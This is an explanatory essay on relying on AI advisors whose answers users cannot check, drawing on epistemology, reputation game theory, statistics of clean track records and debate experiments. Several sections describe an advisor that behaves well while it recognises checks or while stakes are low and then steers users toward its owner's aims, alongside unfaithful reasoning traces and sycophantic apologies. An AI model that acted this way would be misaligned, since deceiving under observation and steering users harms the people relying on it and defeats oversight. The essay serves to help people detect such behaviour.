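# Relying on AI advisors you cannot check: judging their advice and detecting their influence

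## What it means to depend on an advisor you cannot check

An advisor, human or machine, recommends a belief or an action, but the person who has to decide often cannot tell whether the recommendation is right. Patients do not redo their doctor's diagnosis, and few savers could reproduce the calculation behind a pension recommendation. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means holding a belief for reasons that another party has and that you cannot assess yourself. They developed much of the theory with human experts in mind. AI systems now advise people on medicine, money and private life, and many of those people would not recognise a mistake. They have to decide how far to rely on the system, and they need a way to notice if it steers them or if they can no longer manage without it.

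### An advisor that is always right

The blogger Scott Alexander imagined the limiting case of this dependence in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012), a story about a topaz earring that whispers advice to its wearer. Its first advice is always to take it off, and a wearer who ignores this never hears it again. The later advice is always better than what the wearer would have thought of alone, though not always the best possible, and it serves only the wearer's happiness. It begins with major decisions and spreads to bedtimes and breakfast. Eventually the earring hisses instructions to single muscles, and the wearer obeys by reflex. In a chronicle of 274 former wearers, nobody regretted following the advice, and everyone who disobeyed it regretted doing so. Most ended up rich and well loved, but the priests who prepared their bodies for burial found that the neocortex had wasted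 away. A sage who questioned the earring for two hours took it off and told its keepers to lock it in their deepest vault.

On the usual reading, people who hand over every decision lose the ability to decide, and good outcomes do not make up for the loss. Alexander leaned toward this reading himself in the comments. He asked a sceptical reader whether they would swallow a worm that would eat their brain, absorb their goals and then live their life slightly better.

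In 2026 a defender of the earring disputed this. The defender pointed out that the earring pursues no aims other than the wearer's, and that it warns the wearer before saying anything else, when a malicious device could have lied. If wearers keep their affections, tastes and goals after the cortex is gone, the defender argued, then whatever makes them who they are must be in the earring, and anyone who thinks survival is a matter of psychological continuity should count them as alive on different hardware. Objectors answered that the earring replaces the wearer's decisions with better ones rather than reproducing them, just as a grandmaster who relays an engine's moves wins more often but is no longer the one playing.

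The two sides disagree about whether a good life has to consist partly of one's own deliberation, and the story cannot settle that. Both also assume that the advice is right because the narrator says so, an assurance no real user has. A wearer has only the chronicle's count of regrets, and regret requires some of the reflection that the wearers were losing. The earring's defender conceded that present AI systems come with no such guarantee of competence, honesty or loyalty. One of Alexander's readers proposed wearing the earring a day or two a week, and putting it away for a month as soon as it recommends something without a plausible rationale. That would keep the wearer in practice, but it would also exclude any advice whose rationale the wearer cannot follow, including a great deal of good advice.

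### Why dependence can be rational

The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins with beliefs he held without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could perhaps have gathered the evidence for any one of them, but not for all. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational. Suppose A has evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reasons to think that A has carried out the inquiry the claim requires. B then has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe the claim. For Hardwig, this is enough to make it rational for B to believe the claim too, even if B could never conduct the inquiry, judge its merits or understand it.

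These reasons are odd because they concern A rather than the claim. Learning that A has evidence doesn't strengthen the case for the claim, and a chain of people citing one another supports nothing unless it ends with someone who has looked at the evidence. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi accepts the dependence but argues that the layperson does have evidence. That dispute matters little to someone choosing an advisor. Whether or not B's reasons count as evidence, they depend on A's, so B has to investigate A.

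Hardwig defends this dependence by arguing that people who insisted on judging everything for themselves would end up with crude and untested beliefs. He adds that if dependence made beliefs irrational, individuals would become less rational as their society learned more. Scientists also depend on each other in this way. He describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams measured 300,000 events to isolate 47. Many of those authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced.

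Hardwig concludes that laypeople may raise objections but have to let the expert judge whether the objections are any good. Patients who ask other doctors about a cardiologist are still relying on doctors, just more of them. Laypeople can still have grounds to distrust the expert as a person, if the expert has an interest in the outcome, lies, covers for colleagues or gives way to pressure. Hardwig thinks these grounds matter more for laypeople than among peers, who can detect a colleague's bias by testing the argument directly.

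B's inference is harder to make with an AI system. People who know no cardiology can still see a cardiologist's training and years of practice, and these entitle B to assume that an inquiry took place. Software has no such training or career. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes other conditions instead: demonstrated reliability, a match between the system and the domain, and openness about the system's limits. Where these are missing, users are right to withhold deference (adopting an answer because the advisor gave it). But demonstrating reliability requires cases in which somebody found out the right answer.

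### Trust and reliance

Researchers who study decisions made with AI usually treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. A person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes. The evidence for each also differs. Chat records show what users typed next, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they reveal little about users' private beliefs and later decisions.

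Philosophers often distinguish trust from reliance. On a view that goes back to Annette Baier, a person we trust can betray us, while a thing we rely on can only disappoint us. Koskinen's *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (2023) applies this distinction to research. Scientists cannot recheck everything their colleagues do, so they need colleagues who take responsibility for their work. Likewise, a scientist who does not understand an instrument can trust the people who built it and do understand it. But the computations of many machine-learning systems are too fast and complex for anyone to follow, including the developers, so nobody can take full and informed responsibility for them. Scientists can rely on these systems, but they cannot trust anyone, in the full sense, to answer for the results.

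The natural reply is that testing can replace understanding. Koskinen discusses a version of this by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, who hold that scientists may rely on an opaque process as long as they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. She grants that this describes current practice well, but not that it supplies the missing responsible person. If an image classifier labels a seagull a toaster, for example, the scientist will probably notice, but an equally serious, less conspicuous mistake will get through. Her argument concerns science. In commerce, a firm may be legally liable for what its system recommends, but liability compensates for harm only after somebody has discovered it.

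In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that besides the trust that holds between people, there is a second form that can be directed at objects. It consists of relying on something while no longer asking whether it will work. A walker on a pavement trusts the ground in this sense. On a muddy field full of gopher holes, she relies on the ground just as much but tests every step. Nguyen uses climbing to show how the attitude forms. Beginners may know that modern ropes hold and still be unable to stop worrying, so the trainer Arno Ilgner has them jump off the wall repeatedly until they are bored. Through repetition, the evidence that the rope holds becomes a settled disposition, and they are unlikely to question the rope again.

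A user may well come to trust an AI advisor whose suggestions work out every morning, as a climber comes to trust a rope. But each fall tests the rope, while accepting a recommendation tests the advisor only if somebody learns how it turned out. Unlike a rope, an AI advisor can also change overnight, because its owner can update it under the same name. Nguyen makes a similar point about Google Search, whose workings could change without its users knowing, and with them part of how those users direct their attention.

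Following AI advice without question can do harm even in the short run. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who stayed engaged with the reasoning. *Caveat Usor*, a short paper, accepts trust in Nguyen's sense but warns against blind trust. It recommends vigilance, meaning a readiness to suspend trust when signs of malfunction appear. This is sound advice when there are such signs, but it is of little help when an advisor's mistakes look exactly like its successes. How often that happens depends on what one asks.

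### Which answers anyone can check

A checkable case is a question where the person advised can find out, with bearable effort and expense, whether the advice was right. Advice on some questions can be checked within minutes, on others only after years or at great expense, and on some never. All three kinds of question come up in any field where people want advice.

| | Soon and cheaply | Late or at high cost | Never |
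|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Do these two tablets interact? A pharmacist can look it up. | Is this lump harmless? A biopsy or a year of waiting will tell. | Would this patient have had a heart attack without twenty years of tablets? |
| Investment | What does this fund charge? The prospectus gives the figure. | Will the fund beat a cheap index tracker over fifteen years? | Was the chance of a crash that never came 1% or 10%? |
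| Personal decisions | Which route to work is quicker? Try both. | Would another city suit me? Living there for a year would show. | Should I have had children? |

The examples in the last column are hard to check for different reasons. With the heart attack and the crash, there is a fact to find, but it concerns something that did not happen, while with children there may be no such fact. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions generally may have no single objectively correct answer. It also cites earlier work in which AI advice swayed people's moral judgements even though the advice was inconsistent.

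Advice that can't be checked in a single case can sometimes be checked across many. No single patient will learn what the tablets did for them, but a trial with thousands of patients can measure what they do on average. In the same way, a hospital or a bank can check some advice that its patients or customers cannot, if it keeps records and compares them. No similar method helps with the question about children.

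An advisor's track record is its results on the cases that somebody checked, and those will usually come mostly from the first column. People tend to want advice most on the cases in the other two. A good record on questions like whether two tablets interact does not by itself justify trusting the advisor on whether a lump is harmless.

### What can be wrong behind a good record

Suppose a manager buys parts for a pump factory. For two years, an AI system has recommended a supplier for every order. She has followed its advice 500 times, and 490 deliveries came on time and passed inspection. (All figures here are invented.) That is a good record, but it doesn't rule out at least four faults.

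The system may make a rare but serious error, such as misjudging castings for very high pressure, which the factory has ordered only twice. She would learn almost nothing about that error from another 500 routine orders. She would have to test the system on old high-pressure orders whose outcomes she already knows, including some where the supplier failed, and have an engineer inspect any part whose failure could injure someone.

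A systematic bias would look different, because no single choice has to be a mistake. The system may favour large suppliers only because the data contain more of their deliveries. Every part could arrive and work while the factory pays 6% more than it has to, or £120,000 a year on a £2 million budget. The manager cannot see this in her delivery records, because the cheaper firms never got the orders. She could find the bias by sending a random tenth of her routine orders to the system's second or third choice and comparing cost and quality between the two groups.

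Or the system may be steering her choices toward an aim of its owner. Suppose the vendor takes a commission from one supplier, and the system picks this supplier whenever two bids are almost equal. Whether that amounts to manipulation depends on a disputed definition. The random tenth will hardly show it, because the runner-up in a near-tie is about as good as the winner. She needs to know who gains, which is Hardwig's question about the expert with an interest in the outcome. Then she can run the same bids again with the suppliers' names removed or swapped and see whether the same bids still win the near-ties. A clean result is weaker evidence against steering than it would be against bias, since an advisor with an aim may have reason to behave well until the stakes are high.

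Finally, the system may be working properly while the manager loses her ability to judge its advice. Before it arrived, she visited plants and could name two fallback suppliers for every part. Now she cannot, and she would not recognise a bad choice. Examining the system's output would not reveal this loss. To detect it, she would have to choose suppliers for twenty orders before seeing the recommendations, and compare the results with choices she made before the system came. She would do well to run this test first, because the others depend on her knowing which castings are dangerous or which bids are really equal, and she may be losing that knowledge.

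## What a perfect track record shows

In a hypothetical example, a hospital pharmacy has used an AI system for a year to flag dangerous drug combinations. Its pharmacists checked 300 of the system's answers, chosen at random, and found all of them correct. Another 10,000 answers went to the wards unchecked. A short calculation gives a limit on how many of those 10,000 could be wrong.

### The rule of three

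Suppose the system gets a proportion p of its answers wrong. It then passes one random check with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is small, a clean record is likely, and if p is large, it is a fluke. By convention, statisticians draw the line at a fluke of 5%, so they look for the p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper limit on the error rate after n checks without an error, and statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 300 checks the limit is 1%, so the 10,000 unchecked answers could still contain 100 errors.

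The true number may well be lower. A pharmacist who initially thought every error rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely would now expect about 33 errors in the 10,000. But a system with a 1% error rate would pass 300 checks without an error about one time in twenty, so this record doesn't rule out that rate. If one of the 300 answers had been wrong, the upper limit would have been about 1.6%.

More checks lower the limit slowly. It takes 3,000 clean checks to reach 0.1% and 30,000 to reach 0.01%, which few users could carry out. For unusual questions there may be hardly any record. The manager of the pump factory had ordered castings for very high pressure only twice. The shortcut does not work for so few checks, but the full equation gives an upper limit of 78%, so two good castings are compatible with a system that gets most such orders wrong.

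The rule also assumes that the error rate stays the same, so strictly the count starts again whenever the vendor updates the model.

### Errors that a clean record can hide

The pharmacists drew their 300 answers at random, but most people check whatever is easy to check. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 answers concern common pairs of drugs, where the system errs once in 1,000 answers. The other 1,000 concern patients with kidney disease who take six or more drugs, where it errs once in ten. That makes about 109 errors, 100 of them in answers about the patients with kidney disease. If the pharmacists had checked only common pairs, which they can look up in a minute, they would have had a 74% chance of finding no errors in 300 checks. Their limit of 1% would then be correct for common pairs, but they couldn't apply it to the other answers.

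A random sample of 300 from all the answers would have only about a 4% chance of containing no errors, and so would a sample of 30 from the complicated patients. Someone who can guess where the errors are likely can therefore learn as much from a tenth of the checks, although each will probably take longer.

A perfect record is weaker evidence if the checker tends to miss the same errors the advisor makes. If the pharmacists look up interactions in the same database that the vendor used to build the system, a gap in the database will mislead both. A second AI model trained on much the same text may also repeat the first one's mistakes. If the checker overlooks a share s of the advisor's errors, the upper limit rises from 3/n to 3/(n(1 − s)). Overlooking 70% of them raises the pharmacy's limit from 1% to 3.3%, or up to 333 errors in 10,000 answers. Checkers should at least write down their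 own answer before they see the advisor's. The pharmacy could estimate s by having a specialist who works from different sources recheck some of the answers that passed.

Neither precaution helps if the advice is never wrong. Suppose the system also suggests replacements when two drugs clash, and favours those from a manufacturer that pays the vendor when several are equally safe. The pharmacists could check 3,000 suggestions without finding an error while the hospital moved most of its orders to that manufacturer. To detect this bias, they would have to compare the system's choices with a baseline of what the staff would have chosen without the advice.

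### An advisor that waits

Any of these faults can arise without anyone intending it. If the advisor or its owner does have an aim, good behaviour may be part of the plan. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions.

In the model, a decision maker faces a series of questions, and an advisor knows the right answer to each. The advisor is either a friend, who wants her to get the answers right, or an enemy, who wants her to get them wrong. She doesn't know which, but she starts with some probability that the advisor is a friend. Some questions matter far more than others. After each decision, she finds out whether the advice was true.

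A friend always tells the truth, so a single lie exposes an enemy, and the person being advised will ignore everything it says afterwards. An enemy therefore has to choose between doing harm now and keeping its credibility for later. It does better to tell the truth while the stakes are low compared with what may still come, and she comes to rely on it. It lies once a question is important enough, which Sobel describes as cashing in on a reputation.

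A version with only two questions shows where that point lies. Suppose the decision maker answers each question with a probability, and her loss is the stake multiplied by the square of the distance between her answer and the truth. An enemy advisor gains whatever she loses, and she is almost certain that her advisor is a friend.

- If the enemy lies on the first question, it wins nearly the whole of the first stake. She then ignores it, answers 50% on the second question, and loses a quarter of the second stake.
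- If it tells the truth first and lies second, it wins nothing on the first question and nearly the whole of the second stake.

An enemy gains more by lying at once than by waiting only if the first stake is more than about three quarters of the second. If it is answering £1,000 questions and expects a £1 million question later, it will answer the small ones correctly, even if there are hundreds of them.

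*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) adapts a longer example from the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. In each of five rounds, a board appoints someone to a post, such as the chair of a trade union club. A middle-of-the-road candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. A more effective rival is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he shares its preference. If there were only one round, it would choose the middle-of-the-road candidate, because the rival's expected value is one third, which is less than 0.5.

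Over five rounds, the rival has a reason to hide a different preference, because he also values the post. In the equilibrium that Salonen and Wiberg describe, the board appoints him for the first four rounds. Even if he secretly prefers the other policy, he follows the board's policy for three rounds, follows it with probability one half in the fourth, and drops it in the fifth. The board's belief that he shares its preference stays at one third through the first three rounds, because he would have followed its policy whatever he preferred. If he follows it again in the fourth round, the belief rises to one half, because a rival who preferred the other policy might not have done so.

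Under this arrangement, the board can expect about 4.2 over the five rounds, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. Sobel likewise thinks his theory explains why people enter long-term arrangements without binding contracts. An advisor with bad motives can be worth having for a long time, provided the person relying on it becomes careful soon enough.

Experiments suggest that most people do not. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), participants played a game of this kind over twenty rounds. In the main version, the fifth round counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth, and the others were people whose earnings rose the more they misled the receiver. After each round, receivers learned whether the message had been true.

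Roughly a quarter of the human senders (28% in the main version) told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, and they earned more than those who used other tactics. Out of every 100 senders in that version, about 22 were people who would lie in the fifth round after a perfect start, and 20 were honest computers. Yet most receivers who had seen no lie showed no extra caution in the important round. When the researchers told receivers what the senders were paid for, the tactic still worked in the first two games and lost its clear advantage only from the third, and a person taking advice on selling a house or treating a cancer may not face that decision three times.

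In Sobel's model one lie is enough to expose an enemy, because a friend is never wrong. Real advisors make honest mistakes, so a dishonest one can pass off a lie as one. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended the model to insiders and market gurus with imperfect information, and found that they can manipulate prices repeatedly without anyone ever fully finding them out. Similarly, the pump manager knows that ten of her 500 deliveries went wrong, but she can't tell from the count alone whether the system made ten mistakes or made eight and steered her twice.

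### Checks that the advisor cannot recognise

How much a clean record should reassure someone depends on what a steering advisor would have done during the checks. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Suppose the pharmacists give a probability of 1% to the possibility that the system is steering them, and suppose that a system that isn't steering would pass every check. After 300 clean checks, the probability of steering is

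0.01 × L / (0.01 × L + 0.99),

where L is the chance that a steering system would also have passed all 300.

If the system behaves perfectly whenever someone is checking, L is 1 and the formula gives 1%, the same as the pharmacists' starting estimate. If it cannot tell which cases they will check and steers in 2% of all cases, L is 0.98^300, or about 0.23%, assuming that a check always reveals steering. The probability of steering falls to about 0.002%, or one in 42,000. The table shows two cases in between.

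| What a steering system would do | Chance that it passes 300 checks | Probability of steering afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise every check and behave well in it | 100% | 1% |
| Recognise nine checks in ten, and steer in 2% of the other cases | 55% | 0.55% |
| Recognise no checks, and steer only in half of the 1% of cases with the highest stakes | 22% | 0.22% |
| Recognise no checks, and steer in 2% of all cases | 0.23% | 0.002% |

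The pharmacists see the same 300 correct answers in every row. If the system can recognise nine checks in ten, their 300 checks provide only about as much evidence as 30 checks it can't recognise.

Even a simple system can detect when it is being checked. Its owner may know which accounts belong to auditors, or the test questions may be tidier than real ones. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected test conditions and reduced emissions only then. The best protection is to choose cases at random from real decisions after the advisor has answered, so that nobody knows which cases will be checked when it gives its advice.

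The third row of the table, where the system steers only when much is at stake, requires a different way of choosing cases to check. A random sample of 300 contains only about three such cases. If the pharmacists instead checked 20 of the cases with the highest stakes, a system that steers in half of them would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing all 20. If the system did pass, the probability that it steers this way would fall from 1% to about one in a hundred million. These checks take more work and time, since important cases tend to be complicated and their outcomes late, but a few of them can reveal more about this kind of steering than hundreds of routine ones. The pharmacists would still need some routine checks to catch ordinary mistakes.

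Checks that are random, unannounced and weighted toward high stakes therefore provide most of the information in a track record. But they can't detect a system that steers only by favouring some acceptable options over others. It passes every check without having to recognise any, so L is 1 and the probability stays at 1%. Checks also can't reveal an enemy that is waiting for one decision far larger than any before it, because there is no earlier case of that size to check. The decision maker can then look for evidence other than past results, or avoid staking so much on one decision. The enemy in the two-question example held back only because the later stake was bigger. An investor who moves her savings in ten equal steps, and learns the result of each before taking the next, gives an enemy much less reason to wait, and she can stop after the first loss that looks suspicious.

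### When suspicion distorts honest advice

Judging an advisor by its record can also change what a well-meaning advisor says. The friend in Sobel's model always tells the truth. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) asked whether she would still do so if she cared about being listened to in future.

One of his examples is a financial adviser whose client is deciding how much to invest in a risky asset. A good adviser wants what the client wants, while a bad one has surplus stock of the asset to sell and always wants the client to buy more. The adviser's information about the asset is right more than half the time but not always. The client hears her recommendation, invests, and then sees how the asset performed. He updates his view of the adviser, and they play a second round with a new asset.

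In the second round, reputation no longer matters to either adviser, so the good one says what she knows and the bad one says "buy" whatever she knows. The less the client trusts his adviser, the less he is swayed when she says "buy". Suppose a good adviser's information is right 90% of the time. If the client were sure that she was good, he would put the chance of success at 90% after hearing "buy". If he thought it 80% likely that she was good, he would put it at 77%, and if he thought it 50% likely, at 63%. These figures are illustrative, but the formula is Morris's. A good adviser therefore wants a good reputation simply so that her advice will influence the client when it matters.

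This affects what she says in the first round. Bad advisers say "buy" more often than good ones, so saying it lowers the client's opinion of her, and advising against the asset raises it. Morris shows that this holds whichever way the asset then performs, though being right reduces the damage. A good adviser who has reason to recommend the asset may therefore advise against it. If she cares enough about the later round, her first-round advice conveys no information, and a client who understands her position ignores it, which leaves both of them worse off even though they wanted the same thing.

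Morris doesn't conclude that clients should stop judging their advisers. Concern for reputation also makes bad advisers tone down their bias, and the first round helps the client find out which kind of adviser he has. Depending on the numbers, either benefit may or may not outweigh the lost honesty. Sometimes the client would do best to promise the adviser in advance that he won't hold her first-round advice against her, if he could make her believe it.

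With an AI advisor, the owner is usually the one worried about its reputation. A company whose shopping assistant also sells the company's own products might tune it to avoid recommending them, for fear of looking biased, even to customers they would suit best. If the alternatives are acceptable, the assistant's record will contain no errors, even though those customers are getting worse advice than it could give.

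Morris's client at least learns how the asset performed. People who never find out whether advice was right may judge it by whether the advisor keeps changing its advice. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) tested this with 262 participants recruited at Waseda University in Japan. A computer chose a blue or a red pot, which stayed the same throughout the game. Three of the pot's five balls matched its colour. In each round the advisor drew three balls, putting each one back, and told a guesser which colour to choose. Guessers learned the pot's colour only at the end.

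Some advisors earned money when the guess was correct, and others when the guesser chose a particular color, blue or red, regardless of the truth. Guessers knew the chance that their advisor was unbiased, which was 50%, 80% or 100%. In most versions, they had no information apart from the advice. According to the theory, they should then follow every hint, because even an advisor who is probably biased might be honest.

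When the advisor was human and might be biased, guessers followed only about 75% of the hints. They were less likely to follow a hint if it differed from the one before or had already been repeated several times. When they knew the advisor was unbiased, a change still made them less likely to follow the hint, but repetition did not. This fits Kamijo and colleagues' proposed explanation that people take constant advice as a sign of bias and revised advice as a sign of ignorance. Guessers whose advisors changed their hints more often ended up more confident that the advisor was unbiased, even though a change made them less willing to follow the next hint.

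Their caution about revised hints may have been wiser than the theory implies. In almost 90% of cases, unbiased human advisors named the majority colour in their latest three draws and ignored earlier ones. If such an advisor says red three times and then blue, that is three pieces of evidence for red and one for blue, so red remains the better guess. This does not justify the distrust of repeated hints, because, as the researchers point out, a long run of red from an unbiased advisor is strong evidence that the pot is red.

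In other versions, a computer program gave the hints according to fixed rules. The unbiased program named the colour that all its draws so far made more likely, the biased ones always named their own colour, and each made a deliberate mistake 10% of the time. Guessers knew all of this. They followed the programs about 6 percentage points more often than human advisors, with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the true difference could be close to zero. When the program might be biased, guessers still resisted changed hints, and their resistance to repeated hints weakened but did not clearly disappear. Both effects vanished only when guessers knew the program was unbiased. Kamijo and colleagues report that compliance substantially recovered, and they suggest that algorithmic advice could help where people distrust experts, but their figures support a more modest conclusion.

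The largest difference was for biased advisors, whose hints people followed about 15 percentage points more often when the advisor was a program. This was not a mistake in the game, because the guessers had no other information. Outside the game, someone who is less wary of an advisor because it is a machine may overlook its owner's interests. Only 58 people played with the programs, and the programs' rules were simple and public, which is rarely true of a commercial AI system.

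Some guessers with human advisors could also draw one ball of their own in each round. A single draw pointed to the right pot only 60% of the time, but the evidence accumulated over ten rounds. Guessers relied more on whether a hint agreed with their draws so far than on how often the advisor had changed their advice. This weak second source helped them follow fewer of the wrong hints, but their overall share of correct guesses did not clearly rise.

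## How to vet an advisor without being able to check its answers

The guessers who drew a ball of their own had a little evidence about the pot. A landlord who asks an AI system whether a lease clause would hold up in court may have no evidence of his own, in which case he can only examine the advisor. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) deals with the human version of this problem, in which two experts contradict each other and a listener who cannot judge the question has to decide which of them to believe. Hardwig had called such trust blind. Goldman replies that the listener can have good reasons to think one expert knows more than the other, and he lists five places to look for them.

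| Source of evidence | With a human expert | With an AI advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | How well the expert answers a rival's objections | Its explanations, and its replies to follow-up questions or to a rival model |
| Agreement | Other experts who hold the same view | Other models or people who would not make the same mistake |
| Appraisal by third parties | Degrees, licences, ratings | Test scores, independent evaluations, audits |
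| Interests and biases | Who employs the expert, and who gains | Who trained the system, who set it up, who pays |
| Past record | Predictions that came true | Checked answers from the current version |

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best of these. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. A record still has the limits already described, and many of the landlord's questions will never be tested in court.

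*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is less hopeful than Goldman. It argues that evidence of this kind won't reliably take a layperson from doubt to a better justified judgement, because using it well requires some expertise. That may be true of the lease. But the landlord has to act with or without advice, and evidence that one advisor is likely to give better advice than another is useful to him even if he remains in doubt and hasn't yet decided how far to follow the advisor he picks.

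### Arguments the listener cannot follow

Goldman calls claims that only other experts can assess esoteric, and claims that a layperson can check exoteric. Much of an expert's argument is esoteric, but a layperson may still learn something from how a debate between experts goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman gives little weight to quick and smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give them too. They are even weaker evidence when they come from a language model, which writes just as fluently when it is wrong.

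*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) measured how much it helps to have a rival who can object to an advisor's claims. Judges had to choose between two answers to a hard question about a science-fiction story they had not read. In debates, two people who had read the story each argued for a different answer. In single-advisor sessions, one person argued for a randomly assigned answer, so half of these advisors were defending a false one. In both formats, advisors could show short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine.

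Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the single-advisor sessions, although the debates were about a third shorter. The 74% is an average over honest and dishonest advisors, so if judges almost always believed the honest ones, the dishonest ones must have fooled them about half the time.

The judges' errors also had different causes in the two formats. In 52% of their mistakes with a single advisor, the advisor had obscured the relevant evidence. In 46% of their mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an argument or passage that would have helped. More skilful advisors should therefore make debates more reliable and single-advisor sessions less reliable. The experiment was small, with 19 participants, 12 from New York University's debating team, and the researchers added the single-advisor format partway through. When GPT-4 replaced the human advisors, debate had no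 advantage over a single advisor. Michael and colleagues suggest that the model may not yet have argued or deceived well enough for the format to matter.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger AI advisors on the same kind of question. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. Human judges erred in 12% of debates and 22% of single-advisor sessions, compared with 40% when they had no advisor. When the researchers made the advisors more persuasive in tests with AI judges, the judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single advisor.

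These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date. The trend is more worrying for users today, because most of them consult one advisor at a time, and a more persuasive one may be harder to see through. Debate may also help less outside the laboratory, because in both experiments one of the two answers was definitely right and the story contained passages that supported it. The landlord could come close to these conditions by having one session argue that the clause is enforceable and another that it isn't, and by requiring both to quote from the lease and the statute. Someone deciding whether to have children couldn't do the same, because there is no text to quote from.

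### Chess with liars

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2021), Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues proposed a setting in which a chess player receives suggestions from a program that plays much better than she does. The program's goal is either for her to win or for her to lose. She knows the probability of each goal but not which one her program has. They point out that the deceptive program can output anything the friendly one can. The best move may also look strange to a weaker player, so the friendly program may have to recommend moves that look strong as well as being strong.

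Chess enthusiasts have tried something similar, called Deception Chess, with people in place of the programs. A player faced a computer opponent while advised by three stronger players, two of whom secretly wanted the player to lose. The enthusiasts finished only two games.

In the first game, the advisors were not much stronger than the player, who won without working out which advisor was honest. Afterwards the player gave a 70% probability that one of the liars was the honest advisor. The liars had spent much of the game suggesting good moves to gain trust, and one of them talked the player out of a mistake that the honest advisor had proposed. Later the honest advisor recommended a good pawn move, and the player rejected it because it looked like a trap.

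The second player, a beginner advised by strong club players, lost. With time running out, the player captured a rook on a liar's advice, while the honest advisor protested that it was a terrible blunder. The opponent took the player's queen on the next move. The player had also misread chess notation and mistakenly believed there was only one liar, so the loss on its own is weak evidence about deception. But the beginner could not follow more than a move or two ahead, so the advisors had to argue from general principles, which a liar can cite as easily as an honest advisor can. In the reading experiments, by contrast, a judge who knew nothing about the story could at least tell a genuine quotation from an assertion.

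### Explanations and pushback

Many AI systems now show users what looks like a record of their reasoning. Before answering, the model generates intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, which often makes the answer more accurate. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that users should not take this text as an account of where the answer came from. They cite studies in which the text did not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer. Users often don't see the text itself, only a summary by a smaller model or a label such as "analysing". The paper also cites work in which explanations with random content still made people trust a system.

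A model's explanation may be poor evidence of how it reached its answer and still contain claims a layperson can check. Lack and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude, from an argument rather than an experiment, that AI training should warn people against asking models for reasons. If the model tells the landlord that a particular section of a housing act forbids the clause, he can look up the section. He should treat the explanation as a list of things to check and give little weight to whatever he doesn't check. Most people check almost nothing. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to verify it against its source.

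Reasons can also appeal to users without revealing much about the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* measured the values of 121 people and showed them three chatbots' advice on eight everyday dilemmas. When participants chose which chatbot they would want to ask, 40% of their choices went to one that appealed to their values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. Another 31% went to one that appealed to their values and recommended the option they were likely to choose.

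The study measured whom people would ask for advice, not whether they would have decided well. The way the researchers prepared the advice is more revealing. For each dilemma, they generated four replies, using each of two competing values to support each of two decisions. One reply told the user to go to a friend's birthday party because being there shows care. Another told the user to stay home and prepare for work because caring for a friend over the long run means not overextending oneself. If a system can produce a caring reason for either choice, the user learns very little from being given one.

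Another way to test an advisor is to disagree with it and see whether it gives way. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* tested this by running 2,310 scripted exchanges with 14 models and challenging the first answer each time, in words ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, and dropped or replaced it in about 17%.

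The tone of the replies gave little sign of whether the model had changed its claim. In 85% of them the model apologised, praised the user or expressed agreement. A third contained an explicit apology, and in 59% of those the model left its claim unchanged. A user who is told she is absolutely right may not notice that the answer hasn't changed.

Challenging an answer tests its quality only if models defend right answers more often than wrong ones. The study can't show whether they do, because the researchers challenged answers without regard to whether they were right, and about 96% of the first answers to factual questions were correct. It does show that whether a model keeps its answer depends heavily on which model it is and how the user words the challenge, neither of which makes a recommendation more or less sound. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek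 model did so in 40%. When users challenged the grounds for a piece of advice, models kept it about 9 percentage points more often than they kept advice in general. When users questioned the model's right to advise, models kept it about 7 points less often.

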